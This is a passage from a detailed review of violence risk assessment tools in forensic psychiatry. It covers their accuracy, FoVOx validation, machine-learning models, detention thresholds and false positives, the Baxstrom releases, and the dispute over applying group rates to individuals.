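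These results weaken the case for structured professional judgement, but less than they seem to. Staff use changeable items to decide whom to treat and how. If they notice that a patient has started drinking and prevent violence by getting him to stop, his high rating on that item counts against the tool's measured accuracy. A factor can therefore be worth treating even if it adds nothing to the AUC. The results do suggest that a service which only wants to rank patients could save many hours by rating only their histories.

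### Predicting violence on the ward

Tools that predict violence over a single day do better than longer-term tools. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence in forensic psychiatric hospitals* (Ramesh, Igoumenou and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds in 78 samples of forensic inpatients. Nurses fill in short checklists, such as the Brøset Violence Checklist and the DASA (Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression), to predict violence in the next 24 hours. These had a median AUC of 0.83. Longer-term tools such as the HCR-20 and VRAG had a median of 0.68, close to their results after discharge. The 0.83 figure comes from only ten samples, though, and they varied widely.

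A larger independent test found lower accuracy. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 88,124 daily DASA scores for 3,819 patients at a Toronto hospital. The scores predicted a patient's first incident of physical or verbal aggression, including aggression towards property, with an AUC of 0.73 overall and 0.71 on the forensic units.

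An incident occurred within a day after 4.7% of the checklist's top scores (6 or 7 out of 7) and 0.3% of its lowest (0 or 1). The risk was about fifteen times as high after a top score as after one of the lowest, but about 20 of every 21 top scores were still false alarms, mainly because the base rate was low. Fewer than 1% of all the scores came before an incident.

Some of those false alarms may have been patients who would have become violent if staff had not intervened. Staff gave extra medication for agitation to 59% of patients with a high score and 14% of those with a low one. The researchers accounted for the medication in their main model, but they had no record of nurses calming patients by talking to them or moving them somewhere quieter.

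A tool that predicts violence well in one setting may not do so in another. Earlier research found that the original VRAG could predict violence in hospital, but Au and colleagues report that neither of the two studies testing the VRAG-R on inpatient violence found that it could.

### When designers test their own tools

*Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared designers' own tests of nine common tools with tests by other people. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who offends divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool that does no better than chance scores 1. The average was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

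If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a diagnostic odds ratio of 6.22 means that both are about 71%, and a ratio of 3.08 means that both are about 64%. With a base rate of 10%, a flagged patient would then have a 22% chance of becoming violent according to the designers' figures and a 16% chance according to other researchers' figures.

Designers may get better results for legitimate reasons, such as training raters well and choosing the kind of people the tool was meant for. But they also profit from good results through sales of manuals, paid training and work as expert witnesses, and they can easily leave unwelcome results unpublished. The evidence for the effect has limits. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers, and the gap was no longer clear when the researchers counted only "high" ratings as a flag, instead of "moderate" and "high" together. An earlier review of three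 actuarial tools also found an authorship effect, but the VRAG's developers reanalysed the studies of two of those tools and reported similar AUCs whoever did the testing.

The finding on disclosure is harder to dispute. Twenty-five studies had a designer or translator of the tool among their authors, and none declared this as a conflict of interest.

The same caution applies to the reviews. Fazel, one of FoVOx's developers, is a co-author of this study and of the reviews by Ogonah and Ramesh. The 2023 review declares his interest and excludes tests by a tool's own developers from its pooled figures. But much of what is known about how well the established tools perform still comes from a group that developed a newer, competing tool.

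### FoVOx on new patients

Sivak and colleagues have tested FoVOx in a way that most comparable tools have not been tested. They applied the original formula, with its weights unchanged, to 767 patients who had completed Swedish forensic care between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 118 committed a new violent offence during follow-up.

| | Ideal | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC when developed | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
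| AUC in the new patients | 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.26 | 0.20 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.061 | 0.101 |

FoVOx ranked new patients less accurately, as tools nearly always do, and ranked them about as accurately as the older tools did. Its probabilities lost less accuracy. On the usual log-odds scale, the intercepts imply that when FoVOx predicted a 10% risk, the actual risk was about 8% over 12 months and about 12% over 24. A tribunal could tolerate errors of that size, which are much smaller than those of the VRAG-R in Alberta. FoVOx overestimated 12-month risk when it predicted more than 20%, but too few patients had predictions that high to measure the error precisely.

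The Brier scores add little evidence that the tool is accurate, although Sivak and colleagues cite them as support. In the original FoVOx cohort, 6.9% of patients had a violent conviction within 12 months. If the rate was similar in the new group, predicting a 6.9% risk for every patient would have scored 0.064, barely worse than FoVOx's 0.061.

This external validation tested FoVOx in a new period but not in a new place. The patients were new, and follow-up started later, at the end of all compulsory care. But the country, the national registers and the definition of violent crime were the same, and two of the original developers took part. The result is good evidence for using FoVOx in Sweden, but little evidence of whether a predicted risk of 10% would be accurate in England.

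FoVOx2, the updated model, has had only internal testing, on the 906 patients used to build it. Its AUC was 0.77 at both 12 and 24 months. Sivak and colleagues conclude that it performs better than the original FoVOx, which had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.71. The comparison is biased toward FoVOx2 because its weights, unlike those of FoVOx, were fitted to the outcomes being predicted. FoVOx also had an AUC of 0.77 on the patients used to build it.

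The researchers used a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much FoVOx2 benefits from being tested on the patients used to build it. They drew 906 patients at random from the original 906, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then fitted the model to that sample and measured how much worse it did on the original group. The average drop over 500 repeats is an estimate of this advantage. Correcting for it lowered the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC that covers the whole follow-up, from 0.75 to 0.72. The older model's C-index on new patients was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.73. On this fairer comparison, the improvement is about 0.03, and there may be no improvement at all.

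FoVOx2's calibration figures are close to perfect, as expected when a model is tested on the same patients it was fitted to. The paper's abstract gives the 12-month calibration slope as 1.03, but the results section gives it as 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.31. The middle of that interval is 1.03, so 1.30 is probably a misprint.

For now, a Swedish service has better evidence for the old version's probabilities than for the new version's. Sivak and colleagues call for tests of the model in independent samples and other countries.

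### Whether machine learning does better

The tools described so far each add up a dozen or so factors. Machine learning methods such as neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) can use hundreds, and can find combinations that nobody thought to look for. But people usually can't follow how such a model produced its prediction, which is why it is called a "black box".

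Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), again including Fazel, reviewed 40 black-box models from 38 studies of prisoners, psychiatric inpatients and the general public in *Machine learning for violence prediction*. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The top of that range would be a major advance if it were real, but only three studies tested a model on outside data, and one of those reported that its models did not generalise well. Eight studies reported calibration. The reviewers rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias and only three at low risk.

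The most common problem was too little data for such a flexible method. Suppose researchers record 100 facts about each patient, none of them related to violence. About five will still show a "significant" link to violence by chance at the usual 5% level. A model that uses those five will separate the violent patients from the rest in that sample but fail to do so in a new one.

To guard against this, the PROBAST standard is more than 20 people with the outcome for every candidate variable in a machine learning model. Only six of the 40 models met that standard, and 20 had fewer than ten people per variable. The standard is very hard to meet in forensic psychiatry. The FoVOx2 data covered 15 years of discharges from a whole country but included only 172 violent patients, enough for about eight variables, which is too few for a neural network to be of much use.

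A second problem is that, in six studies, the information used for prediction may have overlapped with the definition of the outcome. Such overlap can produce an AUC near 1 even if the model has no ability to predict violence. For example, if researchers use seclusion to identify violence, a note that a patient "went to seclusion after the incident" already contains the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

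That danger is greatest with written records, where machine learning also has the most to offer. Nurses' notes may record a slow change in mood that no checklist item captures. Five of the 38 studies used software that processes text from police reports or medical records. One built its model on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is far weaker than current language models, so its results are a poor guide to what a 2026 system could find in a patient's file. Developers of a newer system would still have to use only notes written before the prediction date, check its percentages against later outcomes, and test it at a hospital where staff write differently.

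Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend using black-box methods only for highly complex data. When the data are a short list of facts such as age, diagnosis and past convictions, there is no good evidence that these methods predict better than a regression whose weights a tribunal can read.

### Tools compared with clinicians

An AUC of 0.69 is unimpressive, but a service that rejects the tools has to rely on clinicians' unaided judgement. Textbooks have long said that tools are more accurate, on surprisingly thin evidence. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews behind that claim and found that none had directly compared tools with unaided judgement. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions in place of clinicians' judgements, but a decision to keep someone in hospital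 may reflect a lack of housing rather than a psychiatrist's view of the risk.

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies that had tested both risk assessment tools and unaided judgement, with a total of 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did. The result held after the researchers allowed for the studies' risk of bias, and across different populations and settings.

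This finding is the best reason to use a tool at all. However, it supports the use of total scores, and HCR-20 assessors are not supposed to rely on a total. In a dataset this large, a statistically significant advantage can still be small. Palo Alto University's summary of an earlier meta-analysis reports no significant difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured professional judgement.

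### Whether using a tool reduces violence

An accurate assessment prevents violence only if staff change the patient's care because of it and the change works. A randomised trial is the only proper way to test whether using a tool reduces violence.

Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues (2013), in *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry*, ran such a trial at three Dutch clinics. They randomised 58 case managers, who had 632 clients between them. One group continued usual care, while the other was to rate each client with the START, ask the client to complete a version of it, and use both to agree a treatment plan with the client. The researchers counted the clients with a recorded violent or criminal incident in the last six months of follow-up.

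| | Assessment group (310) | Usual care (322) |
|---|---|---|
| Any incident, six months before the start | 66 (21.3%) | 70 (21.7%) |
| Any incident, last six months | 56 (18.1%) | 41 (12.7%) |
| Physical violence, last six months | 20 (6.5%) | 21 (6.5%) |
| Threatening aggression, last six months | 27 (8.7%) | 12 (3.7%) |

Incidents fell in both groups, but less in the group with the assessments. After adjustment, the odds of an incident were 1.46 times as high in that group as in the other, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 2.44. This result is compatible with no effect, some harm, or a reduction in the odds of at most about 11%.

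The assessments probably did not make anyone more dangerous. Physical violence was the same in both groups, and most of the difference came from threats. Case managers recorded the incidents and knew which group they were in, so those who had just rated a client's risk of violence may have been more likely to record a threat. Many incidents were also missing from the files. Among clients who agreed to be interviewed, 41% reported an incident in the last six months, compared with 15% of all clients in the files. The analysis of the interviews showed no benefit from the assessments either.

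The programme also reached fewer people than planned. About 35% of clients in the assessment group never received it, and only 23% received it more than once. Clients had already been in treatment for about two years on average, so there was less left for a new plan to change. The comparison was also less clear because the usual-care staff had to rate their clients' historical risk factors at the start of the study. These problems do not fully explain the programme's lack of benefit, since clients who received it repeatedly did no better than the usual-care group. The researchers suggest that case managers may have identified problems they could not solve, such as debt or a destructive relationship.

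Results from hospital wards are more encouraging. The review *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* describes two randomised trials. In the first (Abderhalden et al., 2008), violent incidents fell by 41% and coercive measures by 27% on wards where staff assessed patients with the Brøset checklist. In the second (van de Sande et al., 2011), wards with daily assessments also had fewer violent incidents than the comparison wards.

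Risk assessment doesn't always help on a ward, though it plausibly works better there than with outpatients, because a nurse can act on a high score within hours, whereas an outpatient's case manager may not see him for a fortnight. *Monitoring risk assessment on an acute psychiatric ward* (Florisse and Delespaul, 2020) compared the 26 weeks before a Dutch ward introduced an assessment tool with the 26 weeks after. Aggression did not fall, time in seclusion rose by more than ten hours on average, and nurses felt more stressed and spent more time on paperwork. The study had no comparison ward, so something else that changed that year could explain the results, but the rise in seclusion suggests that a score can prompt staff to lock a patient up as well as to help him.

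There is hardly any evidence on whether using these tools reduces reoffending after release. *Risk assessment tools* summarises a 2018 review of 12 studies of assessment and management tools. Only two crime-related studies mentioned reoffending rates, and the reviewers could not establish whether using the tools reduces reoffending. The trials above involved patients on wards and outpatients already in the community, so they do not show whether a FoVOx percentage or an HCR-20 rating leads to safer discharge decisions. In *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry*, Fazel (2026) calls the findings for the newer models promising and says that researchers still need to study whether and how the models improve decisions.

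## Setting a threshold and counting false positives

Before a service can use a risk estimate to decide whether a patient goes home, it has to choose the level of risk at which it will act. That choice determines how many violent patients the service misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients leaving Swedish forensic hospitals, 110 commit a violent offence within 24 months and 890 do not. This base rate is close to the 10.9% that Wolf and colleagues found. The error rates for this example come from Sivak and colleagues' test of FoVOx on new patients. Over 24 months, a 5% threshold had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 35%, while a 20% threshold had a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 93%.

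| Tool and threshold | Flagged and violent | Flagged, not violent | Violent but missed | Share of flagged patients who become violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoVOx, 5% | 99 | 579 | 11 | 15% |
| FoVOx, 20% | 24 | 62 | 86 | 28% |
| FoVOx2, 20% | 51 | 125 | 59 | 29% |

The 5% threshold identifies nearly everyone who becomes violent, but it flags two thirds of all patients. The 20% threshold does not flag most of the patients who remain non-violent, but it also misses most of those who become violent. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% identifies 75 more patients who become violent and adds 517 false positives, about seven for each additional patient correctly identified.

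FoVOx2 seems to offer a better trade-off between false positives and missed cases, but its error rates were measured on the patients used to build it. The original FoVOx also looked better on its development data, where the 20% threshold had a sensitivity of 55%. In new patients, sensitivity fell to 22%, a much steeper drop than in the AUC, because few of them had a predicted risk above 20%. FoVOx2 could lose sensitivity in the same way.

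Wolf and colleagues also report that 37% of the patients above the 20% threshold offended within 24 months. Calculating this proportion from the sensitivity, specificity and base rate in the same paper gives about 28%. The two percentages would agree if the base rate were about 15%, so 28% is the safer number for a group in which 11% offend.

### The values behind a threshold

Wolf and colleagues fixed the 5% and 20% thresholds before they analysed their data, guided by earlier studies in which about 4% of discharged patients reoffended violently each year. But how much risk is too much depends on how bad false positives and false negatives are, which a reoffending rate does not measure.

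Let *p* be a patient's probability of violence if released. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here detaining someone who would not have been violent, and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Releasing the patient has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Detention is the less costly choice when

$$p \times C_{FN} > (1-p) \times C_{FP}$$

which rearranges to

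$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false positive. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A service that detains people at 5% treats a missed case as 19 times as bad, and one that waits for 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.

The same ratio can be used to measure how much a tool contributes. If each false positive counts as one unit of harm and each missed case as four, using FoVOx in the group of 1,000 results in 62 + 4 × 86 = 406 units with a 20% threshold and 623 with a 5% threshold. Releasing everybody results in 4 × 110 = 440. So at the ratio of four that a 20% threshold implies, using FoVOx to decide who stays in hospital results in only 8% less harm than releasing everybody. At a ratio of 19, the total is 788 units with the 5% threshold and 890 if everybody is detained,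 so FoVOx again helps only a little.

The formula gives the right threshold only if the probabilities are accurate. If a tool exaggerates risk fourfold, as the VRAG-R did in Alberta, a service that detains people at a stated risk of 20% is detaining them at an actual risk of 5%. It is then unknowingly treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false positive.

The formula also leaves out the harm of detaining someone who would have been violent, although he loses his liberty too. To include it, let *D* be the harm of detention to anyone detained and *V* the harm of the violence. Detention is then worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *D*, so the threshold is *D*/*V*. A 20% threshold now means that the violence is five times as bad as the detention.

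The risk of violence and the loss of liberty must be compared over the same period. A Swedish court extends care by up to six months at a time, while FoVOx estimates risk over one or two years. If a patient has a 20% risk spread evenly over two years, his risk in the next six months is about 5%. A court that weighs the two-year risk against six months of lost liberty therefore overstates the benefit of detention about fourfold. The corrected comparison still assumes that detention prevents violence, but detention may only postpone it or move it to a ward, where the victims are nurses and other patients.

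### Who sets the ratio

No English or Swedish statute gives a ratio. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes the balance between detaining people on a prediction and protecting the public as primarily political. Training in psychiatry or statistics does not qualify someone to decide how many months of one person's liberty are worth a lower chance of injury to another.

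Sivak and colleagues warn against using predicted probabilities alone as decision thresholds, and say courts and clinicians must also consider proportionality, clinical need, the public interest, the kind of harm and how imminent it is. They recommend reporting a percentage instead of a label such as "high risk", partly to avoid arbitrary cut-offs. This is sensible advice for report writers, but a tribunal that releases one patient at 12% and detains an otherwise similar one at 18% still has a threshold somewhere in between, even if nobody has stated it.

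An unstated threshold can change with the fears of the people who apply it. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may differ and that the perceived consequences of a bad outcome may influence them. Those consequences follow almost entirely from mistaken releases, which reporters can write about in a way they cannot write about mistaken detentions. ProPublica's *Oregon doctors warned that a killer and rapist would likely attack again* describes a man whom a state board discharged because, under Oregon law, it could no longer class him as criminally insane. A little more than a year later, he faced a murder charge over a fatal stabbing in Portland.

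Publishing a ratio would at least let the public debate it. But one ratio could not suit every kind of violence, because the Swedish definition of violent crime ranges from threats to homicide.

### The number needed to detain

The number needed to detain is the number of flagged people a service would have to keep in hospital to prevent one of them from being violent. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. In the group of 1,000, it is about 6.8 for FoVOx at the 5% threshold and 3.6 at the 20% threshold. It would be about nine if the service detained patients at random.

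Fazel and colleagues reviewed nine widely used tools in 73 samples, with 24,847 people from prisons, forensic hospitals and general psychiatry. For the tools designed to predict violence, they counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. Sensitivity was 92% and specificity 36%.

| Violence tools in the 2012 review | Median | Middle half of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 27–60% |
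| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged people who were not violent) | 91% | 81–95% |
| Number needed to detain | 2 | 2–4 |
| Number safely discharged | 10 | 4–18 |

The reviewers devised the last measure, which is how many people rated low risk a service could release before one of them was violent.

The tools required detaining only two people to stop one, in large part because violence was common in the samples. The median base rate was 32%, so detaining people at random would have required only about three. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same in the group of 1,000, where the base rate is 11%, the tools would flag 101 violent patients and 570 others, and the number needed to detain would be nearly seven.

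An earlier review by Buchanan and Leese (2001) estimated that six people would have to be detained to prevent one violent act. Fazel and colleagues point out that the median base rate in that review was 26%, similar to theirs. But at 26%, detaining people at random would require only four, so the estimate of six presumably assumes a lower base rate. Such estimates are hard to interpret without the base rates they assume.

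The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release, and suggested using them instead to screen out people at low risk. But with a specificity of 36%, the tools rated only about a third of the people who were not violent as low risk, so a patient without a low rating might still have been harmless.

### Rarer and worse outcomes

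*Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) showed that the number needed to detain rises quickly as violence becomes rarer. Buchanan used a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63%, from a test of the VRAG. The first three base rates below are his. The last two rows use the same sensitivity and specificity with the rate of serious violence among Swedish forensic patients and an invented rate for homicide.

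| Outcome | Base rate | Number needed to detain | Number if detained at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violence in a year, self-reported in a US community survey | 17% | 3.5 | 6 |
| Illustrative rate | 10% | 5.6 | 10 |
| Serious assault within six months, patients in a US drug trial | 3.6% | 15 | 28 |
| Serious violent conviction within two years, Sweden | 1.5% | 34 | 67 |
| Homicide (invented rate) | 0.1% | 507 | 1,000 |

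Buchanan's figure for the second row is five, but his error rates give 5.6. The last two rows are probably optimistic, because they assume that a tool for predicting violence in general predicts the worst violence equally well. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that very serious offences such as homicide do not predict reoffending.

Improving a tool reduces the number needed to detain less than one might expect. Buchanan calculated that, at the 3.6% base rate, raising sensitivity by a fifth lowers it only from 15 to 13. Nearly all the people flagged are false positives, and identifying a few more of the violent patients does not reduce the number of false positives. Raising specificity by a fifth would lower the number needed to detain further, to about ten.

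Uncertainty about the base rate matters just as much. Wolf and colleagues cite two British studies in which, within two years of discharge, about 7% of patients were reconvicted of an offence that can carry a life sentence. *Does compulsory community treatment for discharged forensic hospital patients work?*, a review of supervised release, describes 843 patients from an English medium secure unit, of whom 3.1% had such a conviction. Many of them had gone to prison or another hospital first, which may explain some of the gap. With Buchanan's error rates, the number needed to detain would be about eight at a base rate of 7% and 17 at 3.1%.

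Supporters of detention can reply that a killing is far worse than a punch, so the public should accept more false positives to prevent one. Under the cost formula, if a homicide is 1,000 times as bad as two years of needless detention, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. But that is also the average risk in the invented group, so following the formula would bring the service close to detaining everyone. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must either choose a lower ratio or argue, on grounds of justice, that adding up harms is not enough to justify detention.

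### When courts overruled the psychiatrists

A hospital cannot count its false positives while it detains the patients, because if a patient stays calm for years, staff can credit the locked doors, the medication or the supervision. The errors become visible only when patients are released against clinicians' advice. American court rulings twice led to such releases on a large scale.

Johnnie Baxstrom received a prison sentence of at most three years for an assault in New York in 1958. When it expired in December 1961, he was in Dannemora, a prison department hospital for mentally ill convicts. He stayed there because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for a civil hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, because other people facing commitment could have a jury review their case. A jury then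 found no need to keep him in hospital. He left in May 1966, more than four years after his sentence ended, and died the next month during epileptic seizures.

The ruling forced New York to move 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital to 18 civil ones. Staff there expected trouble. According to Monahan, in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, the civil hospitals set up secure wards and trained staff in judo. Steadman, in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), reports what happened over the next four years or so, using detailed records for a sample of 246:

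- Only 26 of the 967 patients went back to a hospital for the criminally insane.
- About 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside.
- Roughly half left hospital for the community at some point.
- Of the 121 sampled patients who did so, police arrested 21 and courts convicted nine, over an average of 28.5 months outside. Monahan adds that only one of the convictions was for a violent act.

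In Pennsylvania, a similar group won their release in *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971). Monahan summarises a follow-up by Thornberry and Jacoby, who found that 14% of 438 patients had injured someone within four years.

Monahan's table lists these results as 80% and 86% "false positives", meaning the share of people predicted to be violent who were not. The false positive rate is the share of non-violent people whom a tool flags. The two measures can differ widely, as with FoVOx at the 20% threshold, where 72% of flagged patients are false positives but the false positive rate is 7%.

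These follow-ups are strong evidence that New York and Pennsylvania were detaining many people who posed little danger, but weaker evidence about patients today. The Baxstrom patients were in their late forties on average and had spent about 14 continuous years in hospitals for the criminally insane, so some may have been dangerous when they were younger but no longer were. Four years later, half were still in civil hospitals, where staff could restrain them. Assault and arrest records also miss much violence. The psychiatrists had not used a modern tool or even written a separate prediction for each patient. Steadman inferred their predictions from the fact that they had not approved a transfer.

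The psychiatrists' judgements had some value. Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Of the approved patients, 6% had a record of assault, against 20% of the Baxstrom patients. The approved patients were about ten years older, which may explain part of the difference.

Other follow-ups from the period gave conflicting results on how well clinicians could identify dangerous patients. At Patuxent, a Maryland institution, courts released 286 patients against staff advice. Monahan reports that 39% to 46% of them committed a new offence within three years, depending on how they were released, compared with 7% of patients whom staff had recommended for release and continued to treat on parole. The treatment may explain some of that difference, and the offences were not necessarily violent. In New York,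 two psychiatrists examined each defendant in a group found unfit for trial and predicted whether they would be dangerous. Police later rearrested 14% of those predicted to be dangerous for violent offences, and 16% of the others, so the predictions were no better than chance.

Researchers of the time also built a threshold into their conclusions. Using age and criminal record, Cocozza and Steadman identified a subgroup of Baxstrom patients in which about one in three proved dangerous. They concluded that the best strategy was still to predict that none of them would be dangerous. That is correct if the only aim is to minimize errors, which treats a missed case and a false positive as equally bad. Anyone who considers a missed case more than about twice as bad as a false positive would have detained that subgroup.

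The 20% assault rate therefore doesn't prove by itself that New York was wrong to hold these patients. But at that rate, keeping all of them in the prison department's hospitals for those four years would have meant 20 patient-years of detention for each patient with a recorded assault, and many of those assaults may have been minor.

### What a false positive costs the patient

The greatest harm of a false positive is the extra time a patient spends detained. In Sweden, one mistaken refusal to discharge a patient can mean another six months before the next review. The median stay of 54 months in Swedish forensic care includes time that patients needed for treatment, so it does not show how much a high risk estimate adds. Baxstrom's case is unusual because his sentence had an end date, so the extra years he was held can be counted.

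A patient can also lose a great deal without a formal decision about discharge. Staff who believe he is dangerous may refuse him leave, keep him on a more secure ward or give him more medication, with its side effects. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, a paper on the ethics of these assessments, links low positive predictive values to over-restricting patients. On the Toronto wards that used the DASA checklist, most patients with a high score received extra medication, although even the top scores were nearly always false positives.

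Long detention can also make later release less likely. Steadman found that assaults had surprisingly little to do with which Baxstrom patients left hospital, and that having someone outside who had kept up an interest in them mattered more. Friends move away and parents die, so a patient wrongly detained for five years may lose the person who would have taken him in.

Detaining false positives also uses money that a health service could spend on people whose need for treatment is greater than their risk to others. Wolf and colleagues cite yearly costs of about €190,000 for a low-security bed and €340,000 for a high-security bed. At the low-security cost, holding the 579 false positives from the 5% threshold for two years would cost about €220 million, and holding the 62 from the 20% threshold would cost about €24 million.

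### If a flag leads to support

All these calculations assume that a flagged patient stays in hospital. Many clinicians would object that they use risk assessments to decide who needs a staffed hostel, drug treatment or frequent visits. A patient who is wrongly flagged then gets help he did not strictly need. That may do him no harm, and any harm would be much smaller than that of two years on a locked ward.

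The objection is a good one, and the threshold formula shows how much it matters. Suppose that violence is five times as bad as detention, which gives the 20% threshold for detention. Suppose also that a support package is one fiftieth as burdensome as detention and prevents one violent offence in five. Supporting a patient is then worthwhile if his risk is above 2%. These values are invented, but they illustrate how the same tool can be too inaccurate to justify detention and accurate enough to justify support. Fazel and colleagues note that violence tools have AUCs not very different from those of tools that predict heart disease. However, a false positive for heart disease may lead to years of unnecessary tablets rather than confinement.

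A low threshold can also save staff time. Wolf and colleagues suggest reserving lengthy assessments for patients who score higher on FoVOx. In the group of 1,000, a 5% threshold would let a service skip the 16-hour structured assessment for about 320 patients, saving more than 5,000 hours. Eleven of those patients would go on to be violent, but a false positive would lead to two days of assessment work rather than two years of detention.

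Support can also be coercive. It may come with compulsory drug tests, staff who can enter the patient's home and a power to recall him to hospital. Closer monitoring uncovers more breaches, so some patients flagged for support will be detained again. The benefits are uncertain. In the Dutch outpatient trial, combining risk assessment with a shared care plan did not reduce incidents.

Reserving support for "high risk" patients would also leave out most of the people who become violent. A large group at modest risk can produce more violence than a small group at high risk, which critics of risk assessment call the prevention paradox. Wolf and colleagues answered in 2018 that FoVOx had placed 55% of the patients who later offended violently in its high-risk group. In the new patients, it placed only 22% there. A service that gave extra help only to patients above the 20% threshold would give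 none to 86 of the 110 who go on to commit a violent offence.

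## Applying a group's rate to one person and reporting it

A tribunal decides about one patient at a time, but the rates it hears come from groups. In an invented example, 100 earlier patients had the same score as the man before the tribunal, and 40 were violent within a year. Forensic psychologists have argued since 2007 about what such a rate means for one person. That year, Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that the margin of error for an individual is so wide that it makes the results of actuarial tools "virtually meaningless".

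### The margin of error for one person

Their argument begins with an ordinary 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. They used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of the sample who were violent, *n* is the number of people in the sample, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 40 violent patients out of 100, the interval runs from about 31% to 50%. Hart, Michie and Cooke then set *n* to 1, because the assessor is considering one person, and the interval widens to 4% to 92%. For Mr B, the invented patient in the VRAG's 17% band, the same step turns an interval of 11% to 25% into one of 1% to 86%.

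*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, by the statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015), explains why the second step is a mistake. In Wilson's formula, *n* is the number of people whose outcomes researchers have already observed. A rate of 40% with an *n* of 1 is impossible, because a sample of one person gives either 0% or 100%. Even with one of those rates, the formula doesn't work. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time.

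Two later attempts to defend the argument used other formulas. Cooke and Michie took one from linear regression, which suits quantities such as weight that can take any value, but not a yes-or-no outcome. Hart and Cooke then used logistic regression on 90 sexual offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended, and again found wide intervals. Those intervals were valid, but they described the average risk of everyone with a given score, and they were wide because the sample was small. Imrey and Dawid invite readers to rerun the published code with every case counted ten times, which shows that the intervals shrink with more data.

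Hanson and Howard had objected in 2010 that no method could pass this kind of test. One person will either be violent or not, so a range meant to cover 95% of his possible outcomes must include both outcomes whenever his risk is between 5% and 95%. A tool that reliably sorted people into groups with 94% and 6% risk would fail, although it would be far better than any tool in use. The HCR-20 would fail too, because a clinician who rates one patient "high" and another "low" also implies different probabilities.

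### Using the rate to make a decision

Scurich and John proposed a Bayesian answer to the dispute in 2012. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which can apply to a single event. Mossman's *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (2015) illustrates the idea with two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A betting ticket pays $1 if the penny comes from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, the results for the nine jars exactly match those for the VRAG's nine bands.

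Of 111 pennies drawn from one jar, 19 were from Denver, which matches the rate of violence in Mr B's band. Neither sister can know whether the next penny will be from Denver, but both know that a ticket paying $1 if it is would be worth about 17 cents. Eighty cents would be far too much to pay, even though 80% lies inside the range that Hart, Michie and Cooke's method gives for one coin.

The calculation for the invented band is short. One of the sisters starts with a standard assumption that amounts to adding half a case to each outcome. For 40 violent patients and 60 others, that gives

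$$\frac{40+0.5}{100+1}=40.1\%$$

Her 95% range for the band's true rate would again be about 31% to 50%. But her probability that the next patient will be violent is a single number, 40%, and she needs only that number to place a bet. A tribunal is in a similar position, because it has to release the patient or keep him whether or not it considers the rate.

Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who developed the VRAG, defended it in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008) by citing more than 40 evaluations of it and its sister scale, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. Those evaluations refute the claim that scores are meaningless, because meaningless scores would not keep ranking people correctly. They are weaker support for the percentages attached to the scores. The developers wrote that observed rates of violence usually matched the published ones, but the later studies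 in Zurich and Alberta found far less violence than those rates predicted. The developers also put the chance that a score is wrong by more than one band below 5%, but an error of one band is enough to double Mr B's stated risk.

### What remains of the objection

The interval from 31% to 50% describes the average for everyone in the band. It does not show how much the patients differ in risk, and the usual follow-up studies cannot measure this.

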